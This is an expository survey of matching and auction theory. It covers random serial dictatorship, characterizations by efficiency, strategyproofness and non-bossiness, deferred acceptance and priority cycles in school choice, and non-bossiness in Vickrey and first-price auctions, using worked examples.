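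Bade (2018) proved in *Random Serial Dictatorship* that if a deterministic mechanism is efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy, then assigning agents to its roles uniformly at random gives exactly the same lottery over allocations as random serial dictatorship (RSD), at every preference profile. This result includes as a special case the equivalence between RSD and top trading cycles with random owners, which Donald Knuth proved independently of Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez. Others had already extended that equivalence to larger families of mechanisms.

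### Why the starting mechanism makes no difference

In one sequential dictatorship, role 1 picks first, followed by role 2 if role 1 took $a$ and by role 3 otherwise. Agents 1 and 2 rank $a, b, c$, and agent 3 ranks $b, a, c$. The table lists what agents 1, 2 and 3 receive, in that order, for each of the six draws. The last column gives the results for the serial dictatorship in which the roles always pick in the order $1, 2, 3$.

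| Agents in roles 1, 2 and 3 | Sequential dictatorship | Serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $a, b, c$ | $a, b, c$ |
| 1, 3, 2 | $a, c, b$ | $a, c, b$ |
| 2, 1, 3 | $b, a, c$ | $b, a, c$ |
| 2, 3, 1 | $c, a, b$ | $c, a, b$ |
| 3, 1, 2 | $c, a, b$ | $a, c, b$ |
| 3, 2, 1 | $a, c, b$ | $c, a, b$ |

Each allocation appears the same number of times in both columns. In both, agent 3 gets $b$ with probability $2/3$ and $c$ with probability $1/3$. The columns differ only in the last two rows, where agent 3 picks first and takes $b$. The agent in role 3 then picks before the agent in role 2, but agents 1 and 2 are equally likely to hold role 3, so each still picks second with probability $1/2$.

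The same reasoning covers every sequential dictatorship, because each remaining agent is equally likely to hold whichever role picks next. It also covers some bossy mechanisms, such as the four-agent one in which role 3 picks before role 4 only if the agents in roles 1 and 2 submit the same ranking. Those rankings determine which role picks next, but not which agent holds that role.

Mechanisms based on trade need a different argument. Bade turns them into sequential dictatorships in small steps. Each step merges the property of two owners and leaves the lottery unchanged.

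Suppose three roles own $a$, $b$ and $c$ and trade by top trading cycles. In the merged mechanism, role 1 owns both $a$ and $b$, and role 2 inherits whichever of them is left when role 1 leaves. Let agents 1 and 2 both want $c$ most, while agent 3, who owns $c$, wants $b$ most. If agent 1 owns $a$ and agent 2 owns $b$, then agents 2 and 3 trade and agent 1 keeps $a$. With the same roles in the merged mechanism, agent 1 also owns $b$ and trades it for $c$. But if agents 1 and 2 swap roles, agent 2 makes the trade and agent 1 inherits $a$, which gives the same allocation as the original mechanism.

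| Owners of $a$ and $b$ before merging | Agents 1, 2 and 3 receive | Owner of both who gives the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 owns $a$, agent 2 owns $b$ | $a, c, b$ | Agent 2 |
| Agent 2 owns $a$, agent 1 owns $b$ | $c, a, b$ | Agent 1 |

The two draws swap places, so each allocation still comes from the same number of draws. At other profiles no swap is necessary. For example, if agent 1 wants $b$, agent 2 wants $c$ and agent 3 wants $a$, the original mechanism makes a three-way trade. In the merged one, agent 1 takes $b$, which she now owns, and agent 2 inherits $a$ and trades it for $c$. Bade shows that either swapping the draws or leaving them alone works at every profile, and that if one draw has to be swapped, so does the draw it swaps with. Repeating the merger eventually produces a mechanism with a single owner at every stage, which is a sequential dictatorship.

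Brokers, who can trade an object but usually cannot keep it, require similar swaps. The one remaining case is when three objects are left and all three have brokers. For this case, Bade uses a theorem that Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001, which says that with three agents and three objects, RSD is the only mechanism that is strategyproof and ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. Drawing the brokers' roles at random produces a mechanism with these properties, so it must be RSD.

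Bade's proof uses non-bossiness before any of these steps. To transform every mechanism, Bade needs a complete list of them. For mechanisms that are efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy, that list consists of the trading procedures that Pycia and Ünver described, plus the three-broker case that their first version missed. Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023), in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, knew of no such list for mechanisms that are only efficient and strategyproof.

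### Do three axioms force the result?

If Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem held for any number of agents, Bade's theorem would not need non-bossiness to determine each agent's chances. Randomly assigning agents to the roles in any efficient and strategyproof mechanism gives a lottery with all three properties, so that lottery would have to be RSD.

The question makes sense only for each agent's chances of receiving each object, not for the lottery over whole allocations. When three agents all rank $a, b, c$, RSD selects each of the six allocations with probability $1/6$. A mechanism could instead select each of three allocations that rotate the objects among the agents with probability $1/3$. Every agent still has a $1/3$ chance of each object, so replacing one lottery with the other does not affect whether a mechanism satisfies the axioms.

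The table above is a good place to see how the axioms fix the chances when there are three agents:

1. If everyone ranked $a, b, c$, equal treatment would give each agent a $1/3$ chance of each object.
2. When agent 3 moves $b$ above $a$, strategyproofness keeps her chance of $c$ at $1/3$.
3. She can no longer get $a$, because whoever had $b$ would gladly swap with her. So she gets $b$ with probability $2/3$.
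4. Agents 1 and 2 have the same ranking, so they share the rest equally.

With more agents, such steps can fail to reach every profile. Brandt and colleagues therefore treated each agent's chance of each object at each profile as an unknown and wrote slightly weakened versions of the axioms as linear equations. If the equations have only one solution, it must be RSD. The equations have $n^2 (n!)^n$ unknowns, which is 1,944 for three agents, about 5.3 million for four and 622 billion for five. In earlier versions of their paper, Brandt and colleagues reported a computer proof of uniqueness for up to five agents, but they withdrew the claim because they doubted their program. Fedor Sandomirskiy and others confirmed uniqueness for four agents and four objects by computer.

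Random serial dictatorship is not the only mechanism that satisfies all three axioms when there are at least five agents and five objects. Basteck and Ehlers (2025) constructed others in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*. Maor Ben Zaquen and Ron Holzman settled all the remaining sizes in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*. In their model, every agent prefers any object to nothing, and some agents get nothing if there are too few objects.

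| Agents | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 or more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only RSD | Only RSD | Only RSD | Only RSD |
| 3 | Only RSD | Only RSD | Only RSD | Only RSD |
| 4 | Others exist | Others exist | Only RSD | Others exist |
| 5 or more | Others exist | Others exist | Others exist | Others exist |

Researchers had focused on markets with equal numbers of agents and objects, where the first open case was four of each. This is the only case with more than three agents in which RSD is unique, so confirming it by computer was misleading about larger markets. Ben Zaquen and Holzman also proved this case by hand, through a long analysis of individual profiles.

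### How to build a rival

#### Two objects and four agents

The simplest alternative to random serial dictatorship (RSD) is also the most attractive. Suppose four students compete for two rooms, $a$ and $b$, and two students prefer each room. As in the four-agent example from the previous section, RSD gives each student her favourite with probability $5/12$. It gives her the other room with probability $1/12$, because the first two students to pick may have the same favourite.

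A rival mechanism avoids this by choosing one student at random from each side. Each student then gets her favourite with probability $1/2$ and never gets the other room. Her chance of getting any room is $1/2$ under both mechanisms, so everyone is better off than under RSD. At the other profiles, the rival mechanism gives the same chances as RSD.

No one gains by lying. If a student who prefers $b$ claims to prefer $a$, three students report $a$ as their favourite, and each gets $a$ with probability $1/3$ and $b$ with probability $1/6$. Her chance of a room is still $1/2$, but her chance of $b$ falls from $1/2$ to $1/6$.

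Ben Zaquen and Holzman describe all the mechanisms that satisfy the three axioms when there are two objects. With four agents, an anonymous and neutral mechanism of this kind is fully determined by the probability that an agent gets their favourite object when two agents prefer each object. This probability can take any value from $1/4$ to $1/2$, so these conditions do not single out RSD, for which it is $5/12$.

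#### As many objects as agents

When every agent receives an object, an alternative to RSD is harder to construct. Basteck and Ehlers introduced the method of starting from RSD and shifting a tiny amount of probability at a few carefully chosen profiles, and Ben Zaquen and Holzman adapted it.

One version uses six agents and six objects. Agents 1 to 4 all rank $a$ first and $b$ second, and their third choices are $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ respectively. Agent 5 prefers $c$ to $d$, $d$ to $e$, and $e$ to $f$, wherever she places $a$ and $b$, and agent 6 can have any ranking. At these profiles, the mechanism lowers the probability of two allocations by a small amount $\varepsilon$ relative to RSD and raises the probability of two others by $\varepsilon$.

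| Change in probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\varepsilon$ | $c$ | $d$ | $b$ | $a$ | $e$ | $f$ |
| $-\varepsilon$ | $b$ | $a$ | $e$ | $f$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| $+\varepsilon$ | $b$ | $d$ | $e$ | $a$ | $c$ | $f$ |
| $+\varepsilon$ | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $f$ | $d$ | $e$ |

Each of these four allocations results from some picking order, so all four are efficient. For agents 1 to 4, the changes cancel out. Agent 5 exchanges a small chance of $e$ for an equal chance of $d$, which she prefers, and agent 6 exchanges the same chance of $d$ for $e$. Agent 6 may dislike this, but her report has no effect on it.

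Only agent 5 might have a new reason to lie. The general rule shifts her probability from her third choice among $c, d, e, f$ to her second. If she pretended to prefer $d$ to $c$, the shift would bring her more of $c$ instead of more of $d$. But in RSD this lie would hurt her when agents 1 and 2 take $a$ and $b$ and she picks third, because she would get $d$ instead of $c$. Each picking order has a probability of $1/720$, so if $\varepsilon$ is no larger than that, she loses at least as much from the lie as she gains. A similar comparison rules out her other lies.

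The mechanism still treats particular agents and objects specially. Averaging it over all renamings of the agents and objects removes this asymmetry and preserves strategyproofness and ex-post efficiency. Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that the shifts do not cancel out in the average, so the result differs from RSD. This disproves uniqueness, but the averaged mechanism gives designers little alternative to RSD because it changes each agent's chance of getting any object by at most $1/720$.

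### Can a rival be better for everyone?

The mechanism for two rooms dominates RSD, meaning that it never gives anyone a worse lottery and sometimes gives someone a better one. Ben Zaquen and Holzman extend this result to all markets with at least two more agents than objects, and to those with at least four agents and more objects than agents. For example, if six students choose among seven rooms, some other mechanism that satisfies the same three axioms dominates RSD. It is still unknown whether RSD can be dominated in this way with five or more agents and equally many objects, or with at least four agents and one fewer object than agents.

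Basteck and Ehlers give a partial answer for a model in which each agent receives an object. They show that no strategyproof and boundedly invariant mechanism dominates RSD. Bounded invariance, defined in the previous section, means that an agent who reorders only the objects ranked below a given object cannot change anyone's chance of receiving that object. The result also holds for every other mechanism that is ex-post efficient, strategyproof and boundedly invariant.

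### Which further axioms single out RSD?

Adding bounded invariance to the three axioms does not make RSD unique again, which answers a question posed by Basteck and Ehlers. The rival for six agents and six objects is anonymous, neutral and boundedly invariant, and if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, it is also non-bossy. Ben Zaquen and Holzman build such rivals for any market with at least six objects and at most one more object than agents. With at least eight objects, they can also ensure that when an agent moves an object up one place in her ranking, nobody else's chance of getting it rises.

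Non-bossiness has little effect here because it applies only when an agent's own lottery stays the same. Each of agents 1 to 5 can switch the shift on or off, or redirect it, by changing their report. But any such change alters that agent's own chances under RSD by much more than the shift does, so non-bossiness never applies to the changes that would distinguish the two mechanisms.

A condition on whole allocations works better. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, uses a probabilistic version of Maskin monotonicity. If preferences change but each agent still prefers their object in some allocation to everything they preferred it to before, the probability of that allocation must not fall. RSD is the only rule that satisfies this condition, ex-post efficiency and equal treatment of equals, even when rules are defined as lotteries over allocations.

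In the two-room example, the added condition rules out the rival. Consider the allocation that gives $a$ to agent 1, $b$ to agent 2 and nothing to agents 3 and 4. Agents 3 and 4 rank having nothing last whatever they report, so monotonicity applies in both directions when they change their rankings, and the allocation's probability must stay the same. The rival never selects this allocation when agents 1 and 2 prefer $a$ and agents 3 and 4 prefer $b$, so it could not select it when all four prefer $a$ either. The same argument applies to any other pair of agents, which leaves no allocation to select when all four prefer $a$.

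For deterministic mechanisms, the condition is the same as ordinary Maskin monotonicity, which is equivalent to strategyproofness and non-bossiness together. For lotteries, it is stronger than strategyproofness. Adding non-bossiness of the agents' chances to strategyproofness still does not imply the condition, since the rival for two rooms is also non-bossy because an agent who changes her report always changes her own chances.

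In *The Random Priority Mechanism Is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair* (2026), Pycia and Troyan strengthen the incentive condition in another way, by requiring the mechanism to be obviously strategyproof. This means that whenever an agent has to act, the worst result she could get by following her true preferences must be at least as good as the best she could get by departing from them. A housing office that calls students in one at a time and lets each choose a room meets this condition, because a student who takes her favourite available room is certain to get it, and no other choice could get her anything better.

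According to one theorem, RSD is the only obviously strategyproof, efficient and symmetric mechanism within a certain class of games. As Brandt and colleagues summarize it, the class consists roughly of games in which one agent at a time either picks from a subset of the remaining objects or passes, with the roles drawn at random. This gives a designer a practical reason to prefer RSD to its rivals. Students picking rooms in turn can see for themselves that honest choices are best, whereas under the six-agent rival they would have to trust a calculation about shifts of less than one part in 720.

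## Can a mechanism respect priorities and stay non-bossy?

Random serial dictatorship gives every agent the same chance, but school districts usually want to favour some children at particular schools. A school might put siblings of current pupils first, then children who live nearby, and break the remaining ties by lottery. In the standard model of school choice, each school $s$ has its own strict priority order $\succ_s$ over students and a fixed number of seats. Students rank the schools and may declare some unacceptable. The priorities are public, so only students can misreport.

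In this model, a student has justified envy if she prefers a school to her own assignment and that school admitted someone with lower priority than her. An allocation is fair if no student has justified envy. It is stable if, in addition, no student prefers an empty seat to her own assignment and no student attends a school she finds unacceptable.

### Why priorities rule out neutrality

Priorities conflict with neutrality, just as existing tenants' rights do. Suppose three schools have one seat each. School $a$ gives priority in the order $2, 3, 1$ and school $b$ in the order $1, 2, 3$. If all three students rank the schools $a, b, c$, a stable mechanism must give $a$ to student 2. If they all rank them $b, a, c$, it must give $b$ to student 1, so it can't be neutral.

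A mechanism can still satisfy a weaker symmetry, in which swapping both the names and the priority orders of the two schools also swaps the students assigned to them. If every school used the same priority order, the only stable mechanism would be the serial dictatorship with that order.

### Deferred acceptance

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure in 1962 that always finds a stable allocation:

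1. Each student applies to her favourite school. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to her next choice. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the rest.
3. When no student has another application to make, the provisional acceptances become final.

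As *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) explains, deferred acceptance differs from immediate acceptance because its acceptances are temporary. A student therefore loses nothing by applying to a popular school first. The result is stable because a school rejects a student only when it fills its seats with higher-priority students, and later applicants can replace those students only if they have even higher priority. Every student also likes the result at least as much as any other stable allocation.

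Deferred acceptance is strategyproof, and *Matching and Market Design* (2019) gives a short proof. Suppose some report gets a student into school $x$. That allocation stays stable if she lists only $x$. By a known theorem, the same students get places in every stable allocation, so with this list, any allocation that leaves her without a school is unstable. Adding the schools she truly prefers to $x$ only gives her more possible objections, so those allocations remain unstable. A list that is truthful down to $x$ therefore gets her $x$ or something better, and the rest of her list doesn't matter because the procedure never reaches it.

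### How one application changes two other assignments

Now let the students have different rankings, with the same priorities at $a$ and $b$. School $c$'s priorities make no difference in this example.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1's ranking | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Student 2's ranking | $b$ | $a$ | $c$ |
| Student 3's ranking | $a$ | $c$ | $b$ |
| School $a$'s priorities | 2 | 3 | 1 |
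| School $b$'s priorities | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If all three report truthfully, student 3's application to $a$ starts a chain of rejections:

| Step | Applications | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students 1 and 3 to $a$, student 2 to $b$ | $a$ rejects student 1 |
| 2 | Student 1 to $b$ | $b$ rejects student 2 |
| 3 | Student 2 to $a$ | $a$ rejects student 3 |
| 4 | Student 3 to $c$ | None |

Student 1 gets $b$, student 2 gets $a$ and student 3 gets $c$. If student 3 ranks $c$ first instead, everyone applies to a different school in the first step, so student 1 gets $a$, student 2 gets $b$ and student 3 still gets $c$. Student 3 has changed both other students' assignments without changing her own, so deferred acceptance is bossy.

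It is also inefficient, because under truthful reports students 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping. The swap would give student 3 justified envy of student 1, even though student 3 doesn't get $a$ in either case. Since student 1 gains if student 3 ranks $c$ first, students 1 and 3 can manipulate the mechanism together.

If student 3's favourite really is $c$, she can make the reverse change and report $a, c, b$, which leaves her with $c$ but pushes both other students down to their second choices. *When Manipulations are Harm[less]ful?* (Afacan and Dur, 2015) points out that, with strict preferences, every bossy mechanism lets some student hurt another without changing her own assignment, because reversing a change of report that helps another student hurts that student.

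Student 3 can even profit from her influence if schools hear appeals. Her true favourite is $a$. If she ranks $c$ first, student 1 gets $a$, and student 3 can then appeal to $a$ because she has higher priority there than student 1. Kojima (2011), in *Robust stability in matching markets*, studies this combination of misreport and appeal. Strategyproofness doesn't rule it out, because the misreport alone gains her nothing.

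### Is every stable mechanism bossy?

Kojima (2010) proved in *Impossibility of stable and nonbossy matching mechanisms* that no mechanism has both properties. The theorem is about markets in which schools report preferences too, and it requires that neither a student nor a school can change other assignments without changing its own. *Matching and Market Design* presents a proof with three students and three schools with one seat each:

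| Participant | Reported ranking |
|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | $z, y, x$ |
| Student 3 | $x, y, z$ |
| School $x$ | $1, 2, 3$ |
| School $y$ | Accepts no one |
| School $z$ | $3, 2, 1$ |

The only stable allocation gives $x$ to student 1, $z$ to student 3 and nothing to student 2. Students 1 and 3 would rather swap, but student 2 also wants $z$ and has higher priority for it than student 1.

Now suppose student 2 declares every school unacceptable. The original allocation is still stable, but so is the swap. If the mechanism selects the swap, student 2 has changed the others' schools while still getting nothing.

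If the mechanism keeps the original allocation, suppose school $y$ starts accepting students and ranks them $1, 2, 3$. Student 1 prefers $y$ to $x$, so the original allocation is no longer stable, and the swap is the only stable allocation. School $y$ still gets no one, but its report has changed what the others get. The mechanism is therefore bossy in either case.

*Theory Bossiness* contains a computer-checked proof of a version in which doctors and hospitals can also choose between different contracts. Matsubae (2010) showed in *Impossibility of Stable and Non-damaging bossy Matching Mechanism* that stability conflicts even with a condition weaker than non-bossiness.

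The second case of the proof relies on a school changing its report, so the theorem doesn't apply when priorities are public. Afacan and Dur show that a stable and non-bossy mechanism then exists, namely school-proposing deferred acceptance. Schools make offers in order of priority, and each student holds the best offer she has received so far. Variants of this mechanism assign college places in Turkey and high school places in Ireland.

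In the example with schools $a$, $b$ and $c$, school $a$ makes its first offer to student 2 and school $b$ to student 1. They accept whether or not student 3 ranks $c$ first, so she has no influence over them. If she does rank $c$ first, however, students 1 and 2 could swap without giving anyone justified envy, and student 1 can cause this swap by claiming that only $a$ is acceptable. Student 1 then turns down $b$, which makes an offer to student 2. Student 2 leaves $a$ for $b$, and $a$ eventually makes an offer to student 1. The mechanism is therefore not strategyproof.

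Student 1's lie also helps student 2. Afacan and Dur prove that this mechanism is harmless, meaning that a student who misreports without hurting herself never hurts anyone else. They also show that it is the only stable and non-bossy mechanism whose result never depends on the presence of a student who refuses every school.

José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà proved in 1994 that student-proposing deferred acceptance is the only mechanism that is both stable and strategyproof, provided that students can declare schools unacceptable. Deferred acceptance is bossy with the priorities in the example, so no mechanism can be stable, strategyproof and non-bossy with those priorities.

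### Priorities without cycles

Ergin (2002) identified the priorities that cause the problem in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities*. When each school has one seat, a cycle consists of two schools $a$ and $b$ and three students $i$, $j$ and $k$ such that

$$i \succ_a j \succ_a k \quad \text{and} \quad k \succ_b i.$$

In the example, school $a$ ranks student 2 above student 3 and student 3 above student 1, while school $b$ ranks student 1 above student 2. If schools have more seats, a cycle also requires enough other students with high priority to fill the remaining seats. A school with a seat for everyone can't be part of a cycle because it never has to reject anyone.

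By Ergin's theorem, deferred acceptance is Pareto efficient if and only if the priorities contain no cycle, and it is group strategyproof under exactly the same condition. Because deferred acceptance is strategyproof, it is also non-bossy exactly when the priorities contain no cycle. Narita (2021) found two errors in Ergin's proof but confirmed the theorem with another proof in *Comment on “Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities”*.

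If deferred acceptance is inefficient because two students want to swap schools, the priorities contain a cycle. Suppose each school has one seat, student $i$ gets $a$, student $k$ gets $b$, and each prefers the other's school. Stability implies that $i \succ_a k$ and $k \succ_b i$. The swap can't be stable, because students like the outcome of deferred acceptance at least as much as any other stable allocation. So it must give some third student $j$ justified envy, say of student $k$ at $a$, which means $j \succ_a k$. But $j$ had no justified envy when $i$ held $a$, so $i \succ_a j$. These priorities form the cycle $i \succ_a j \succ_a k \succ_b i$. If $j$ envies student $i$ at $b$ instead, the same argument works with the two schools reversed.

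If school $a$ instead used the order $2, 1, 3$ and school $c$ used the same order as $b$, the cycle would disappear. Student 1 would keep $a$ when student 3 applied, so student 3 would go straight to $c$ without starting a chain. Students 1 and 2 would both get their favourites.

Few sets of priorities pass this test. With one seat per school, priorities pass only if the students can be divided into groups of one or two that every school ranks in the same order, so schools can disagree only about the order within a pair. For ten students and a given order at the first school, only 89 of the 3,628,800 possible orders at a second school avoid a cycle. A district that gives priority to children who live nearby will usually violate the condition, because schools in different neighbourhoods favour different children.

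Other properties also lead to acyclic priorities. Kojima shows that a stable and strategyproof mechanism can be immune to a misreport combined with an appeal only if the priorities contain no cycle, and that deferred acceptance is then the only such mechanism. *Efficient Priority Rules* does not assume any priorities at the start and shows that efficiency, strategyproofness and a consistency condition together imply deferred acceptance with acyclic priorities.

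### What the alternatives give up

A district with cyclic priorities can keep strategyproofness and non-bossiness by giving up stability. In the school choice version of top trading cycles, each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there, who can take the seat or trade it. In the example, student 1 trades her claim to $b$ for student 2's claim to $a$. Student 3 gets $c$ and has justified envy of student 1.

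| Mechanism | Schools of students 1, 2 and 3 | Stable | Efficient | Strategyproof | Non-bossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | $b, a, c$ | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| School-proposing deferred acceptance | $b, a, c$ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | $a, b, c$ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate acceptance | $c, b, a$ | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Immediate acceptance gives $a$ to student 3 and $b$ to student 2 in the first round, so student 1 has justified envy of student 2. Immediate acceptance remains non-bossy when schools have different priorities, because a failed application still has no effect on anyone else. In deferred acceptance, by contrast, student 3's application to $a$ displaces student 1 before it fails.

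The choice between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles depends on what a priority means. If it protects student 3 from losing $a$ to someone with lower priority, the district needs a stable mechanism. If it is only a claim that student 2 may trade, student 3 has no reason to object to the trade. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reports that, when each school has one seat, no efficient and strategyproof mechanism has less justified envy than top trading cycles.

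Chinese college admissions use compromises between immediate and deferred acceptance. Students apply as in deferred acceptance, but acceptances become final after each block of $e$ choices. With $e = 1$ this is immediate acceptance, and with no limit it is deferred acceptance. The compromise can have the disadvantages of both. With $e = 2$, the chain in the example involves only the students' first two choices, so the mechanism is bossy. Afacan and Dur note that the mechanism is also manipulable for every finite $e$, and show that whenever a student can gain by lying, some profitable lie hurts another student.

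### Limits on bossiness in deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance satisfies weaker forms of non-bossiness. If a student moves the school she receives to the top of her ranking, the old allocation is still stable, because she now has no reason to envy anyone. Deferred acceptance selects the stable allocation that students like best, so she keeps her school, and every other student either keeps hers or gets one she prefers.

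Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez introduced another limit on bossiness in *Local non-bossiness* (2024, last revised February 2026). They prove that deferred acceptance is locally non-bossy, meaning that no student can change who attends her school without changing which school she attends. If $c$ had two seats in the example and student 4 held the second, student 3 could still decide which of the other two students went to $a$, but she couldn't replace student 4 while keeping her own seat. Similarly, an unassigned student can't change who else is unassigned unless she gets a place herself.

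Any strategyproof and locally non-bossy mechanism also prevents a group of students at the same school from gaining by a joint misreport. Deferred acceptance is the only stable mechanism that prevents such manipulation. The successful manipulation in the example involves students at different schools, since student 1 attends $b$ and student 3 attends $c$.

The result depends on how schools choose students. Duque-Rosas and colleagues show that local non-bossiness can fail if a school doesn't simply admit its highest-priority applicants up to its capacity. This could matter for a school that wants a balanced mix of students, since its choice between two applicants may depend on who else it admits.

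Local non-bossiness is most useful when students have a secondary goal that concerns only their schoolmates. Reporting the true ranking of schools is then still optimal under deferred acceptance. But if student 3 also wants her friend, student 1, to get into $a$, she has a reason to rank $c$ first. Duque-Rosas and colleagues show that even one student who cares about assignments at other schools can make it impossible for any mechanism to be both stable and strategyproof.

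## Do the tensions persist with money or divisible goods?

Payments can compensate an agent who misses out on the best room, and a divisible good like irrigation water can be split equally among agents. Both make equal treatment easier, but in most of these settings strategyproofness and non-bossiness together still conflict with efficiency. The main exception is dividing a single good when each agent has an ideal amount.

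### The Vickrey auction

In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins the object and pays the second-highest bid, while the losers pay nothing. Suppose three bidders value an object at \$10, \$7 and \$4. The table shows how bidder 2's bid affects the price if the other two bid their true values. For comparison, the last column gives the price in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid.

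| Bidder 2's bid | Winner | Price in a Vickrey auction | Price in a first-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$7 (honest) | Bidder 1 | \$7 | \$10 |
| \$9 | Bidder 1 | \$9 | \$10 |
| \$5 | Bidder 1 | \$5 | \$10 |
| \$0 | Bidder 1 | \$4 | \$10 |

The Vickrey auction is strategyproof because a bidder's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. Bidder 1 gets the object for \$7 with any bid above \$7, and an honest bid wins exactly when the object is worth more to her than the price. Bidder 2 could win only by outbidding bidder 1, and would then pay \$10 for something worth \$7 to her.

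With money, an agent's assignment includes her payment, so non-bossiness means that no one can change another's object or payment without changing her own. The Vickrey auction violates this, since bidder 2 can move the price anywhere between \$4 and \$10 while still losing and paying nothing. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that when there are only two bidders, a losing bidder who wants to help the winner can bid zero so that the winner gets the object for free.

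The influence runs in one direction, because bidder 1 can't change bidder 2's outcome without giving up the object. *Influence in private-goods allocation* (Raghavan, 2020) proposes conditions of this kind for settings where non-bossiness is unattainable, and the Vickrey auction satisfies the condition that influence never runs in a cycle.

A losing bidder can also use her influence to raise the price. *Non-bossiness and First-Price Auctions* (Pycia and Raghavan, 2022) reports that all the major online advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2019. Bidders had suspected that others, possibly including fake bidders working for the seller, were manipulating the price.

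The first-price auction is non-bossy. If a bidder changes her bid but still loses, the highest bid among the others stays the same, so the same person wins and pays the same amount. A winner who changes her bid changes her own payment, so this case can't violate non-bossiness. But the auction isn't strategyproof. If bidder 1 values the item at \$10 and the highest other bid is \$7, she gains nothing by bidding \$10 and almost \$3 by bidding just above \$7.

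Pycia and Raghavan prove that the first-price auction is essentially the only auction that is non-bossy, efficient in equilibrium and never leaves anyone worse off for taking part. They assume bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution. Suppose three bidders draw values uniformly between \$0 and \$12. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, each bids two thirds of her value, so a bidder with a value of \$9 bids \$6. In a Vickrey auction she would pay the higher of the other two values, which also averages \$6 when she wins. By a standard result, her average payment is the same in every efficient auction in which losers pay nothing. If the auction is also non-bossy, the losers can't affect her payment, so she must pay \$6 whenever she wins, as in the first-price auction.

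Far fewer mechanisms are both strategyproof and non-bossy. For a single object, Paes Leme and colleagues show that the only such mechanisms that never leave a bidder worse off are sequential posted prices. The seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each the object at a price set in advance, until someone accepts. If the seller first offers it to bidder 2 for \$6, she buys it, although bidder 1 values it more. No such mechanism is always efficient, and none maximizes the seller's expected revenue in general.

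Lotteries can technically restore non-bossiness. A seller could run a Vickrey auction 99.9% of the time and otherwise offer the object to a random bidder at a random price. Any change in a bid then changes the bidder's own chance of getting the object, so the mechanism is non-bossy. Paes Leme and colleagues use a construction like this to explain why they consider only deterministic mechanisms. The lottery does little to limit bidder 2's influence on the winner's price, because she still loses almost nothing by lowering her bid from \$7 to \$4.

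### Ignoring the payments

Another version of non-bossiness concerns only who gets the object. If a bidder changes her bid without changing whether she gets the object, the change must not affect which other bidder gets it, but it may affect payments. The Vickrey auction satisfies this condition, since a bidder who loses either way can't affect which of the others wins. The condition still excludes auctions in which bidder 3's losing bid decides whether bidder 1 or bidder 2 gets the object.

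Thomson notes that neither version of non-bossiness implies the other. The one that ignores payments restricts the outcome less, but it also applies when the bidder's own payment changes. Its main advantage, in his view, is that it doesn't exclude the Vickrey auction. Paes Leme and colleagues cite a 2015 theorem by Conan Mukherjee that any single-object auction that is strategyproof, anonymous and non-bossy in this sense must allocate the object as a Vickrey auction with a reserve price does. In such an auction, the seller keeps the object if no bid reaches a set minimum.

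Paes Leme and colleagues point out that the condition has no obvious strategic purpose. Bidder 1 cares about the price as well as the object, and so would anyone who bribed bidder 2 to lower that price.

### Equal treatment through payments

Even with money, full anonymity is impossible when there is one object, because if two bidders both value it at \$10, only one of them can have it. But if the winner pays \$10, neither bidder gains anything, so they are equally well off. Without money, no deterministic mechanism can make two students equally well off if they rank the rooms identically.

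*Characterizing Vickrey allocation rule by anonymity* (Ashlagi and Serizawa, 2012) builds on this idea. Its condition, anonymity in welfare, requires that two bidders who swap valuations also swap how well off they are. If the seller always hands out the object and never pays the bidders, the Vickrey auction is the only mechanism that is strategyproof, anonymous in welfare and individually rational, meaning that no one ends up worse off than if she had stayed away. The theorem also covers several identical units when each bidder wants one, and the winners then all pay the highest losing bid.

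For two bidders and one object, the proof is short:

1. If both value the object at \$10, the loser can't gain anything and individual rationality protects her from losing anything. Her gain is therefore zero. The winner's must be zero too, so the winner pays \$10.
2. Now suppose bidder 1 values the object at \$10 and bidder 2 at \$7, but bidder 2 wins. She pays at most \$7. If her true value were \$10, she could report \$7 and gain at least \$3 instead of the zero she gets in a tie. Strategyproofness rules this out, so bidder 1 must win.
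3. If bidder 1 paid more than \$7, she could bid slightly above \$7, still win and pay no more than her bid. If she paid less, say \$5, a bidder with a value of \$6 could claim \$10 and gain \$1 instead of losing. So she pays exactly \$7.

The Vickrey auction is bossy, so no non-bossy auction can have these properties. Neutrality is irrelevant to this conflict because, with a single object or identical units, there are no distinct objects to rename.

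### Rooms and a fixed sum of money

Suppose three students each receive one of three rooms and a share of a \$300 fund. A designer might want to give extra money to whoever gets the worst room, depending on how much she dislikes it. Svensson and Larsson (2002), in *Strategy-proof and nonbossy allocation of indivisible goods and money*, show that no strategyproof and non-bossy mechanism can do this. Such a mechanism can produce only finitely many distributions of the money, however many valuations the students might report.

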